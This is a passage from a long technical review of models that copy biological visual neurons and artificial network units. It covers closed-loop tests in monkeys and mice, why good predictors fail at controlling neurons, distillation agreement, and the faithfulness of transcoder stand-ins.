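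The errors also depended on which family the metamers were made for and which they were tested on. In one person's hV4 models, metamers made for VGG worked fairly well for other families, but those made for other families worked less well for VGG. MobileNet showed the reverse pattern. A claim that some change leaves the response unaffected would therefore pass more easily with a second twin from the MobileNet family than with one from VGG. A researcher who tries only one second twin cannot tell how strict the check was.

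These metamers look nothing like photographs, so the models may agree better on realistic images. Ono and colleagues also note that families with more models put more constraints on the search, which could explain some of the differences in direction. Their models predict voxels, so the disagreement might be larger or smaller for single neurons. They did not show the metamers to anyone in a scanner, so nobody knows which family, if any, was right.

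The study still makes Karantzas and colleagues' V4 check look more valuable, since it shows that two designs fitted to the same responses can disagree. But that check concerned images that strongly excite or suppress a neuron, and twins that agree about those might still disagree about what the neuron ignores. Lad and colleagues told Gemini to include claims about what a neuron ignores, such as an object's identity or material. Their test hardly examines these claims, because it counts only the best of 15 varied pictures. If changing the material ruined the response in ten of them, the description could still pass because of the other five.

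A stricter test would require all 15 pictures to work on twins from several families. If the twins disagreed on some images, the researcher could show those few to the animal, and the recorded responses would be evidence against at least one twin.

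## Predictions taken back to the living neuron

In a closed-loop test, researchers use a twin to design images, then show them to the neuron it copies. This usually takes two days. On the first day, they record the neuron's responses to natural images. Overnight, they fit the twin and use its gradients to make new images. On the second day, they show these images to the same neuron and compare its responses with the twin's predictions. If they don't match, the twin is wrong, even if other twins make the same predictions.

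The new images have to differ from those used in the original recordings in a way that could expose a mistake, since a twin that relies on texture will do well on ordinary photographs even if the neuron responds to curves. The test also needs controls, such as showing each neuron the images made for other neurons, since a neuron might fire strongly at a synthetic image only because the image has high contrast.

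### The first closed loops

Two groups published experiments of this kind in 2019. For *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues recorded from V1 in mice. Their twin had a core of three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons and a linear readout for each one. They used it to synthesise each target neuron's most exciting input. Many of these images contained patterns that are common in natural scenes and more complicated than the Gabor patches expected from textbook accounts. The living neurons responded more strongly to these images than to the control images, so the patterns were not just errors in the twin.

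Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo studied V4 in macaques. The targeted neurons were on average about 40% more active when the monkeys saw synthetic images than when they saw natural ones, according to MIT's account of the study, carried by Neuroscience News as *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. The team also tried to excite one recording site while keeping the others quiet, but only partly succeeded when the sites' receptive fields overlapped.

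Both experiments mainly tested whether a twin could find images that evoke a neuron's strongest responses. A twin can do that and still be wrong about weaker responses, or about which changes to an image don't affect the neuron's response.

### What a neuron ignores

A claim about what a neuron ignores is harder to test, because the twin has to be right about a whole set of images. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested such claims in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed each mouse 5,100 photographs and fitted twins with a median normalised correlation of 0.71. For each neuron, they synthesised the most exciting input and then 20 "varied exciting inputs". These 20 images had to differ from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, but the twin's predicted response to each had to be at least 85% of its response to the most exciting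 input.

The team first tried the method on a simulated simple cell and a simulated complex cell, and both results were correct. The 20 images for the simple cell were nearly identical striped patches, while the stripes shifted from one image to the next for the complex cell, which ignores their exact position.

The twins of real neurons showed a new kind of invariance, which Ding and colleagues call bipartite invariance. In many of them, one part of the receptive field had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain almost any crop from a particular texture. The textured part tended to prefer finer detail than the fixed part, so these cells might help detect the boundary between an object and its background.

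To check this in living mice, the team chose 500 neurons at random from those whose 20 images varied a lot. On average, the varied images drove these neurons to 75% of their response to the most exciting input, where the twin had predicted 85%. The correlation between predicted and observed responses was 0.75. In a control test, the neurons responded much more weakly when the team changed the most exciting input by the same overall amount in random directions. They also responded weakly to natural image patches that were just as close to the most exciting input, so the twin had identified the particular changes that each cell tolerates.

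In two of the mice, Ding and colleagues showed ten varied images per neuron, 20 times each. Only 18.4% of the 1,490 images produced a response significantly below 85% of the response to the most exciting input. This figure understates how many images fell short, because 20 noisy repeats are not enough to detect all of them. The team calculated that they would expect this result if the images typically reached only 64% to 73% of the response to that input. The images did excite the cells, but somewhat less than the twins predicted.

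The images would have been hard to find any other way. The team ran 41 million crops from natural images through the twins, and only 0.006% reached the 85% level. They also checked that the mice's visual systems could tell the varied images apart. A simple classifier used the activity of the whole recorded population to identify which of two images the mouse was seeing, with a median accuracy of 80%.

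Ding and colleagues also applied the method to the twins of the MICrONS mouse, whose wiring is known. Neurons in V1 tended to be more invariant than the neurons that send them input, which would make sense if each stage of processing discards a little more detail. However, nobody can repeat the closed-loop test on those cells because the animal is dead.

### Steering several neurons at once

Researchers can also use a twin to look for a change to an image that affects one neuron but not its neighbours. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried this in the IT cortex of three macaques by slightly altering ordinary photographs. They typically worked with ten recording sites at a time, each of which could include several neurons, and fitted the twin to responses to at least 10,000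 photographs.

The twin's core was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. During training, a program slightly altered each photograph in the way most likely to make the network misclassify it, and the network learned to classify the altered photograph correctly.

For each photograph x, the program searched for a small change δ. The predicted effect on the recorded sites is the list of differences

Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x)

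The intended effect is Δ · û, where û is the pattern of changes the experimenter wants, scaled to length 1. The rest of Δ is the side effect, which the search keeps within a fixed limit. Gaziv and colleagues measured both in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural images. A site's ordinary responses span about 4σ from weakest to strongest.

Suppose the goal is to make only the first of three sites more active, and the three responses change by 3σ, 0.5σ and −0.5σ. The intended effect is 3σ, and the side effect at the other two sites is √(0.5² + 0.5²)σ, or about 0.71σ. The team divides the side effect by √(n − 1), where n is the number of sites, so that results for different numbers of sites can be compared. Here that gives 0.5σ, so the intended effect is six times the side effect.

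In one experiment with seven sites, the team targeted three in turn, using altered versions of 50 photographs. These raised the targeted site's response by an average of 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, and the other sites' responses changed little. The most responsive of the three fired at between 54 and 294 spikes per second for the unaltered photographs and at an average of 514 for the altered versions.

Four more experiments used targets that combined several sites. The intended effect averaged 2.7σ, about 2.6 times the side effect. The team also divided the MIT logo into 11 columns, treated each column as a target for six sites, and showed a monkey altered views of 12 everyday scenes. The logo was recognisable in a plot of the average changes in response.

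The changes to the photographs were hard to see, but the team judged this by eye and did not measure what the monkeys noticed. The team also had to tailor each change to its photograph. The twin predicted that adding the same pattern to every photograph would have no net effect, whatever the pattern.

The twin overestimated the intended effects here as well, predicting roughly 4σ to 10σ, depending on the target, in simulations run before the experiments. It was better at predicting which targets would be easy to reach. However, in three of the four experiments, the team had chosen the eight targets that the twin predicted would be easiest and the two it predicted would be hardest. The wide gap between these groups made the ranking easier to get right, and the average of 2.7σ mostly describes favourable targets.

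Gaziv and colleagues used a simulated monkey to look for the source of the over-prediction. They treated units from the twin's core as its neurons, fitted a new readout to them and repeated the procedure. The ratio of intended effect to side effect was only a fifth of what the new twin predicted, even when they fitted the readout on as many images as ImageNet contains. The core was exactly right in this simulation, so errors in the readout alone can cause a large shortfall.

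### Eleven levels from one photograph

Prince and colleagues made the test stricter by requiring a twin to produce a graded series of responses as well as strong ones. They compared two twins of neurons in the face patches, parts of the IT cortex where many cells respond to faces. Both twins had a ResNet-50 core, one with standard training and the other with adversarial training. The team fitted the readouts on responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the twins predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well, as hundreds of other networks do.

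The test images came from feature accentuation, a technique that Chris Hamblin, Thomas Fel and colleagues presented in 2024 for showing what a network unit responds to in a given photograph. Prince, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, had already applied it to models of visual cortex. The search for a neuron's most exciting input usually starts from noise and pushes the predicted response as high as possible. Feature accentuation starts from a real photograph, the seed, and a target response t. In outline, the program follows the twin's gradient to reduce

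(f(x) − t)²

and stops when the predicted response reaches the target. The result is still recognisably the same photograph, with the features that the twin uses made stronger or weaker.

Prince and colleagues chose 10 seeds and set 11 target levels for each, some below the response to the seed and some above it, for a total of 110 images per site and twin. According to the Kempner Institute's account of the wider study, target levels lay both within the neuron's natural range and far beyond it. The next day, the team showed the images to the monkey and, for each seed, correlated the measured responses with the target levels.

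| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey, mean correlation | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Second monkey, mean correlation | 0.308 | 0.711 |

Each figure is an average over five sites, and the gap is much larger than the variation between sites. The two cores share an architecture and the readouts came from the same recordings, so the gap is probably due to how the cores were trained.

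In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) also compared the images by eye. Images from the adversarially trained twin had stronger continuous outlines, such as face-like curves. Images from the standard twin mostly had altered textures, such as fur-like patterns. As in the earlier examples of curves and texture, both twins predicted well, but changing only the texture had little effect on the neurons.

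Other groups keep their synthetic images realistic by searching through an image generator trained on photographs. Prince and colleagues deliberately avoided this. A generator that makes every image look natural may hide a twin's mistakes. That would help someone who only wants to excite a neuron, but it makes the experiment a weaker test of the twin.

Correlation can overstate control because it ignores scale. Images meant to raise a neuron's firing from 20 to 120 spikes per second could have a correlation of 1 even if they raised it only to 30. In practice, noise lowers the correlation more when the real effect is small, so the correlation partly reflects the size of the effect. If the responses to both sets of images were equally noisy and rose linearly, the size of the effect relative to the noise would be r / √(1 − r²). This gives 1.65 and 0.53 in the first monkey and 1.01 and 0.32 in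 the second. By this rough calculation, the standard twin's images changed the neurons' firing about a third as much as the other set did in both animals.

The team had tested only ten sites, picked for their reliability, and a network that emphasises outlines might also have an advantage specific to face patches. Binxu Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a broader comparison of ten networks, using recordings from V3, V4 and anterior IT in five macaques. The networks included AlexNet (an older, simpler design), several ResNets, and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate each patch to the others. For each site, the team used the network layer that best predicted its responses.

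All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs about equally well, but the images made with them looked very different. Only images from the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently changed the neurons' firing in the intended steps, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. These images tended to emphasise shape, while those from the other networks emphasised texture. The benefit of adversarial training therefore extends beyond face patches and beyond one architecture.

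### Images on which two twins disagree

Controversial stimuli are images designed to make two twins' predictions as different as possible. For twins f and g, a program looks for an image that makes

f(x) − g(x)

as large as possible, and then for another that makes it as small as possible. At least one twin has to be wrong about each of these images, so a few of them can reveal more than thousands of photographs.

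Prince and colleagues made such images for the two ResNet-50 twins and showed them to the monkeys. Only the adversarially trained twin's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses.

In *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, Binxu Wang (2025) reports that the neurons' firing fell for images where the standard twin predicted a strong response and the adversarially trained twin a weak one, and rose for images where the predictions were reversed. Wang concludes that the twins share the features that let them both predict responses to photographs. Wang also concludes that, among the features they don't share, the adversarially trained twin's are closer to what the neurons respond to, while the standard twin's are more often spurious.

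### Why a good predictor can fail at control

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains these results with a simplified linear model. The twin predicts the response to an image as w · x, where x lists the image's features and w lists the fitted weights. To control the neuron, a program has to change the image along w, the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. This direction can include features that hardly vary among natural images. An error in the weight of such a feature has little effect on predictions for photographs but can ruin an image designed with the twin.

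Take two uncorrelated features with variances of 1 and 0.01 across natural images. The neuron responds only to the first, so its true weights are (1, 0). Suppose the fitted weights are (1, 3). The covariance between the twin's predictions and the neuron's true responses is then 1. The variance of the true responses is also 1, and the variance of the predictions is 1 + 3² × 0.01 = 1.09, so

correlation = 1 / √(1 × 1.09) = 0.96

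This is an excellent twin by the usual standards. The weight of 3 is badly wrong, but the second feature typically differs from its average by 0.1, so the error shifts a typical prediction by only 0.3.

Changing an image by one unit along the fitted weights raises the first feature by 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the second by 3/√10, or about 0.95. The twin predicts that the response will rise by 1/√10 + 3 × 3/√10 = √10, or about 3.16. The neuron doesn't respond to the second feature, so its response rises by only 0.32, a tenth of the prediction. The change in the second feature is more than nine times its usual variation, so the new image is unlike any natural one.

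| Change to the image | First feature | Second feature | Twin predicts | Neuron does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit along the fitted weights | +0.32 | +0.95 | +3.16 | +0.32 |
| One unit along the true weights | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| A controversial image | −1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |

The last row resembles what happened in the monkeys. The image raises the response predicted by a twin with a spurious feature, but lowers both the response predicted by an accurate twin and the neuron's actual firing.

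A weight of 3 in place of 0 may seem an unlikely mistake, but many small mistakes have the same effect. In ordinary regression, the typical error of a weight is about

σ / √(n v)

where σ here is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of images and v is the variance of the feature. With 1,000 images and a noise level of 1, the error is about 0.03 for a feature with a variance of 1, and 0.3 for one with a variance of 0.01. A hundred features of the second kind, each with an error of 0.3, add up to an error of length √100 × 0.3 = 3. The correlation is again 0.96 and the neuron again changes by a tenth of the prediction. Deep networks supply thousands of features.

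A ridge penalty shrinks these poorly determined weights more than the others, which should help. But researchers usually choose the penalty's strength by how well the model predicts, and these weights have little effect on prediction scores.

The theory also fits how the images look. Fine detail varies less than coarse structure in natural photographs, so the worst-determined weights should involve fine detail. Binxu Wang and colleagues report that the twins that failed at control tended to produce fine-grained patterns that had little effect on neurons. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore many small pixel changes, so a readout on top of such a network probably has fewer misleading features to pick up.

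Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view by a different method in *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*. They looked for the image changes that matter most to a population of neurons in V1 or V4. Measures based only on a fitted model's local gradients can be sensitive to changes that are so rare in natural images that the recordings barely constrain the model's response to them. Their alternative averages over increasing amounts of blur in the image, which gives more weight to variation that natural images do contain.

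If the theory is right, more recordings should improve control much faster than prediction. With four times as many images, each error in the example halves. The correlation rises only from 0.96 to 0.99, but the neuron's change rises from 10% to about 31% of the predicted amount. In Gaziv and colleagues' simulated monkey, the shortfall was still fivefold with an enormous number of images, which suggests that this improvement has limits. Their simulation used a deep network, whose features can respond to small pixel changes in ways that the linear theory leaves out.

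Researchers could also change the search by keeping accentuated images closer to the range of natural ones, as Binxu Wang and colleagues suggest. In the example, limiting the second feature to twice its usual variation would force the program to raise the predicted response mostly through the first feature, the one the neuron responds to. Researchers would need to base this limit on the statistics of photographs, because the twin's predictions don't show when an image is unnatural.

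### Predicting the effect of another twin's images

Some twins that failed to control neurons could still predict which images from other twins would work. The same example explains why. If an accurate twin supplies the images, only the first feature changes, as in the second row of the table. The inaccurate twin's large wrong weight is then multiplied by zero, so its prediction is exactly right. It makes serious errors only when an image contains an unusual amount of the second feature, and following its own gradient produces such images.

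So a twin that is useless for designing images may still be good enough for checking them. A researcher could make candidates with one twin and discard those that other twins predict will have no effect. This check would rule out the image in the first row, because an accurate twin would predict an increase of only 0.32. The check fails if the twins have learned to depend on the same spurious feature.

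For the same reason, it is better to screen real photographs than to synthesise new images. No photograph contains nine times the usual variation in the second feature, so the twin's error stays small. The search will still tend to pick photographs that the twin overestimates, but the error is bounded. This limit may also help explain why the best photographs worked as well as synthetic images when Cowley and colleagues tested their compact V4 models on living neurons.

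### How far adversarial training helps

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, found similar differences in models of human fMRI responses. They fitted readouts to 14 standard networks and to several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, using data from areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The models' prediction scores were almost the same. The team then looked for the small change to each photograph that would alter a model's prediction the most:

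s = max |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, with the size of δ limited to ε

The changes were small enough that people in a pilot test could not detect them. In one standard model of a face area, a barely visible change to a picture of a face pushed the predicted response to an extreme value, while a shuffled version of the same change had almost no effect. The adversarially trained models were much more stable. Changes designed on one standard model had little effect on the others, whereas changes designed on an adversarially trained model tended to affect many models.

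That transfer counts in favour of adversarial training. The argument from stability is weaker. McNeal and Ratan Murty reason that a model of the brain shouldn't react much to changes people can't see. Yet Gaziv and colleagues pushed sites in the IT cortex beyond their normal range with changes that were hard to see, so a good twin of those sites has to be sensitive to the same hard-to-see changes. fMRI signals pool many neurons and may well be steadier, but McNeal and Ratan Murty did not show the altered photographs to anyone in a scanner.

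Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four leading adversarially trained image classifiers with controversial stimuli. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two of the classifiers to choose different categories, usually with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the same two categories.

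Each classifier agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The majority choice of the other participants agreed with an individual's choice at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' result is less bad than it sounds, because exactly one of the two classifiers has to agree with a given person on every picture, so the four were bound to average about 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one classifier was clearly better than the rest, as one of the two twins was in the monkeys, but it didn't.

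Seventeen other adversarially trained classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer figure. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues tested categories rather than the responses of neurons, so a network could do badly on their test and still provide useful features for a twin. But their result makes it unlikely that all adversarially trained networks have learned the same features as the brain. Two twins built on such networks may both perform well on a graded series and still disagree about other images. A physiologist could use controversial stimuli to find out which twin is right about a particular neuron.

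## Copies of units in artificial networks

Researchers can record any number of noise-free responses from an artificial unit, so noise and short recording sessions can't explain why a copy gives the wrong activation. This makes artificial networks a good place to find out why copies fail.

### Copies of single units

Even so, researchers seem to have published almost no separately trained twins of single artificial vision units. They have little need for such twins because they can test ideas on the unit itself. Lad and colleagues turned descriptions of cortical cells into new pictures, which they had to test on twins. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a similar procedure for units in image classifiers, but feeds the pictures straight into the network. It scores each description by the share of its pictures that strongly activate the unit.

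The nearest equivalent to a twin is a pruned network. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, looked for the smallest part of an image classifier that still produces one filter's activations. They ranked the classifier's kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one filter to another, by

average of |a · ∂f/∂a|

Here a is a kernel's output at one position, f is the target filter's activation, and the average runs over positions. The product estimates how much f would change if the kernel's output dropped to zero. The team added up each kernel's scores across 2,000 photographs, kept the highest-ranked kernels and deleted the rest without retraining.

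One team tested 896 filters from the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In a version of the network that they had trained to rely on few kernels, half of the kernels leading to each filter were enough to reproduce its activations with a correlation above 0.99. With fewer kernels, the results varied widely. One filter in the third layer had 12,864 kernels leading to it, and a network of 13 of them still produced highly correlated activations, but the copies of some other filters deteriorated quickly. The correlations may be a little too high because the team scored the pruned networks on the same photographs they had used to rank the kernels.

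A pruned network is part of the original, which makes it a weaker test of copying than a model trained from scratch but more useful for explanation. Every connection in the pruned network also exists in the original, whereas a separately trained model might compute the right activations differently. Hamblin and colleagues could therefore use pruning to separate the computations within polysemantic filters. For a filter that responded to both terriers and metal objects, they grouped the images and extracted a smaller network for each group.

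### Copying a unit from its inputs

Copying an artificial unit is much easier for someone who can also record the units that feed into it. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2a − b), where a and b are the activations of two units in the previous layer. It returns 2 when a is 1 and b is 0, and 1 when both are 1. Those two records are enough to work out the weights, 2 and −1, and the copy is then exact for every input.

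A record in which the unit returns zero is less informative, because it shows only that the weighted sum wasn't positive. The curve detector 3b:379 returns zero in 89% of cases, so most images would only narrow down its possible weights. But the fitting problem is still convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution.

Magen, Joshi and Vardi copied a whole network this way in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The original was a small image classifier with four hidden layers and an accuracy of 72.15% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories. They recorded the activations of its units for 4,000 images and trained the copy on these records, without access to the original's weights. Training took about five minutes on one graphics processor. On new images, the copy chose the same category as the original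 99.48% of the time.

The copy is a single artificial neuron that repeatedly takes a weighted sum of a list of numbers and adds the result to the end of the list. Each weight applies to the number a fixed distance back in the list, so two connections between the original's units that span the same distance would have to share a weight. The team avoided this by spacing out the steps at which the neuron computes each unit. With four units at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, for example, each pair of units is a different distance apart, so every connection gets its own weight.

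The "single neuron" has room for every weight in the original, so it is less of a compression than it sounds. Magen and colleagues don't claim to have reduced the number of parameters. Their experiment shows that copying can be nearly perfect when the training data include the intermediate steps. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can learn every neuron of this kind from final outputs alone. That result concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary networks may be easier to learn.

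Physiologists can't record all of a cortical cell's inputs, so a twin of the cell has to learn every step between the image and the cell's response from those two alone.

### Why students disagree with their teachers

Most evidence about copying from outputs comes from distilling whole classifiers, where the student is trained to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each category. Engineers usually judge a student by its accuracy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues instead measured agreement, the share of test images for which student and teacher choose the same category.

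Two accurate networks will agree on many images even if neither has copied the other. If one is right 75% of the time and the other 95%, they must agree on at least 70% of images. As a baseline, the team trained other students on a different teacher and compared them with the original teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did, so a large part of the agreement had little to do with copying.

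Copying worked on an easy task. Researchers trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits, then trained a second network with the same architecture to reproduce its outputs on a much larger collection of images. With enough examples, the two agreed on more than 99% of test images. But agreement stayed below 80% when the researchers tried this with ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 categories.

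A lack of capacity can't explain this, because the student had the same design as the teacher, and the teacher's weights would have made it a perfect copy. Larger students also did little better when the teacher was an ensemble of networks.

Too little data was another possible cause of the gap between student and teacher, but more or different images narrowed it only slightly. The team used an ensemble of five networks as the teacher and tried many ways of altering the training images to add variety. The best method produced 86% agreement between student and teacher, compared with 84.5% for ordinary flips and crops. In a separate test, the team trained students on photographs that had not been used to train the teacher, and agreement was still only about 85%.

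The main cause was optimisation, the process of finding good weights. Students often failed to match the teacher even on the images they trained on. With heavily altered images, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only 60% of the training set. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, training the student for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%.

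To check whether gradient descent could find the solution at all, the team started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

θ_student = λ θ_teacher + (1 − λ) θ_random

With λ at 0.25 or less, training converged to a poor solution. At 0.375, the student's agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100%. So a perfect copy existed, but training could find it only from a starting point close to it. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference, as agreement on test images was about 77% with or without them.

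A shortage of data may still be the main problem elsewhere. Cowley and colleagues' small V4 networks, for example, did badly until a teacher supplied them with far more training data. But more data can also make optimisation harder. Stanton and colleagues found that extra images gave more information about how the teacher would behave on new images, but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on all the training images at once.

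Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, again found that agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher. They used a version of CIFAR-10 with about six million synthetic images, so a student could train on up to 20 times as many images as its teacher had. As the student's training set grew, agreement on training images and agreement on test images converged. Beyond that point, more images of the same kind are unlikely to raise agreement, which again suggests that a shortage of data does not explain the gap. They warn that they had not tuned the training settings for this experiment, and that some students had a different architecture from their teachers.

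They also compared the networks' internal units one by one, and found that distilled students were no more similar to the teacher than students that had learned from the correct labels. In one small network, the similarity was about 0.78 for distilled students and 0.84 for the others, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, however, so this comparison could miss a match in a different position. On a measure that ignores order, distillation did make image classifiers more like their teachers overall, especially when training data were scarce. But a researcher who wants a copy of one particular unit can't count on finding it in a student that learned only from the teacher's final outputs.

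These results bear only indirectly on twins, because a twin predicts one number rather than 100 probabilities, and a unit in an early layer computes something much simpler than a whole classifier. Magen and colleagues' 99.48% isn't directly comparable with the 86%, since they used a smaller network and a tenth as many categories. Together, the results still suggest that adding capacity may be the wrong remedy when a large twin of a deep unit fails. If the twin also fits its training images poorly, a better starting point or recordings from intermediate layers may help more.

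### Stand-ins that fail on unfamiliar data

Researchers make some copies by simplifying the original network. They remove detail from its internal activity, check that the outputs hardly change, and study what is left. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such a copy still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

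In the main experiment, researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 200,000 strings of brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict which closing bracket came next, the networks had to find the most recent bracket that was still open. The networks did this with attention, which compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier position and takes information mostly from the position with the best match.

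The team then simplified the keys and queries in the second layer. Using 1,000 training strings, they found the directions in which these 32-dimensional vectors varied most and kept only the top few. With four dimensions kept, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

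The four dimensions seem to have captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That was enough for familiar strings, which tended to be shorter. The simplification removed the finer distinctions needed for unfamiliar strings because they accounted for little of the variance. Twins that fail to control neurons have a related problem, because features that barely vary among familiar images can matter a lot for unusual ones.

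Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers that predicted computer code one character at a time. They trained the transformers on Java, then simplified one attention component at a time by reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16. The component most sensitive to this change seemed to help the network repeat names from earlier in the code. When the next character belonged to a repeated word, simplifying this component left 75% of the originally correct predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in languages the network had not been trained on.

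A stand-in can also do better than the original. In another version of the bracket experiment, the team forced all the attention onto the single best match. This simplification used no data, so it couldn't have been overfitted to familiar strings. It matched the original well on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on strings nested more than ten deep. Someone who relied on the stand-in would therefore have overestimated how well the original handled deep nesting.

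Fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might narrow these gaps, but researchers can't include every kind of input a network will receive. The problem has persisted in newer methods. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list poor generalisation to new kinds of data among the main limits of research on networks' internal mechanisms.

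### Replacing parts of a working network

A copy whose activations closely match the original's may still be useless to the rest of the network, because later layers may amplify a small error in one direction, while a large error in another may have little effect. In a replacement test, researchers measure how much the copy's errors matter by putting it in the original's place and seeing how the network's output changes.

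*Curve Circuits* provides an early example of copies that could be swapped into a network. The team wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, building up from simple edges to curves. The resulting curve detectors approximated the originals in InceptionV1 on drawn curves, but they were less robust to changes in colour and texture. The network's later layers process photographs that vary in both, so replacing the original detectors with the copies and testing the network on photographs would show how much this weakness affects it.

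Nobody could write a whole modern network by hand, so researchers now train replacements for entire layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* uses sparse autoencoders, which convert a layer's activations into a longer list of features, only a few of them active at once, and then rebuild the activations from that list. The original layer still has to run, because the autoencoder needs its output. A transcoder instead predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer's computation.

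In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested this on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The version they used cuts an image into patches and processes them in 12 layers. In each layer, attention moves information between patches, then a small network called an MLP processes each patch separately. An extra position, the class token, gathers the information that CLIP uses to classify the image.

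The team trained transcoders to imitate all 12 MLPs, with at most 128 features active at each position. In an ordinary transcoder, the output for a layer depends only on features from that layer. A cross-layer transcoder also uses features from all the earlier layers:

ŷⱼ = z₁W₁ⱼ + z₂W₂ⱼ + … + zⱼWⱼⱼ

Here ŷⱼ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer j, zᵢ lists the active features in layer i, and the matrix Wᵢⱼ converts them into a contribution to layer j. The attention parts of the network were unchanged. The table gives the network's accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

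| MLPs replaced | With transcoders | With cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last two | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last five | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Last nine | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| All twelve | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| All twelve, for the class token only | 80.5% | 80.9% |

Replacing the last five MLPs barely reduced performance, but replacing all 12 reduced it by 10 to 12 percentage points. The cross-layer transcoders looked more accurate when evaluated one layer at a time, capturing an average of 90% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs. But the team had trained them on activations from the intact network. Once the early MLPs are replaced, each later transcoder receives slightly wrong inputs and adds its own errors.

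The loss also depends on the network and the type of transcoder. A version of CLIP with smaller patches scored 84.3% before any replacement, and between 70.8% and 83.1% with all 12 MLPs replaced, depending on the rule for which features could be active. The smallest loss for this network was therefore 1.2 points.

Accuracy is a weak test of whether a copy is faithful, because two networks that are each right 80% of the time could disagree on as many as 40% of images. For the final layer alone, Chatzoudis and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two versions assigned to each category. These barely changed, which is better evidence of a faithful copy. For the other rows of the table, it would help to know how far accuracy falls when the same MLPs are deleted, because if the network hardly needs its last two, almost anything could replace them. The class-token result is less impressive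 than it looks, because the original MLPs still processed every patch.

The team trained and tested separate transcoders for each dataset, so these figures apply to images like those the transcoders were trained on. Friedman and colleagues' experiments suggest that the losses could be larger on other kinds of image.

### The proxy fidelity problem

A stand-in could pass all of these tests and still work differently from the original, which Barez and colleagues call the proxy fidelity problem. It can reproduce the outputs using features and circuits that don't exist in the original, and a researcher who studies it may then attribute those features and circuits to the original.

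A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has to return the larger of two numbers, a and b. The original has a hidden unit h and computes

h = max(0, b − a), output = a + h

while the stand-in has a hidden unit g and computes

g = max(0, a − b), output = b + g

The original and the stand-in give identical outputs for every possible input, so testing on new inputs would never distinguish them. But the original's hidden unit is active only when b is larger, while the stand-in's is active only when a is larger. Anyone who relied on the stand-in to learn when the original's hidden unit is active would therefore reach the opposite of the correct conclusion.

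The transcoders for CLIP raise the same difficulty. In the original network, the last MLP receives only the input to its own layer, while the cross-layer transcoder builds that MLP's output directly from features in all 12 layers. Information from early layers can reach the last MLP in the original too, but only indirectly, through a running total to which each layer adds its output.

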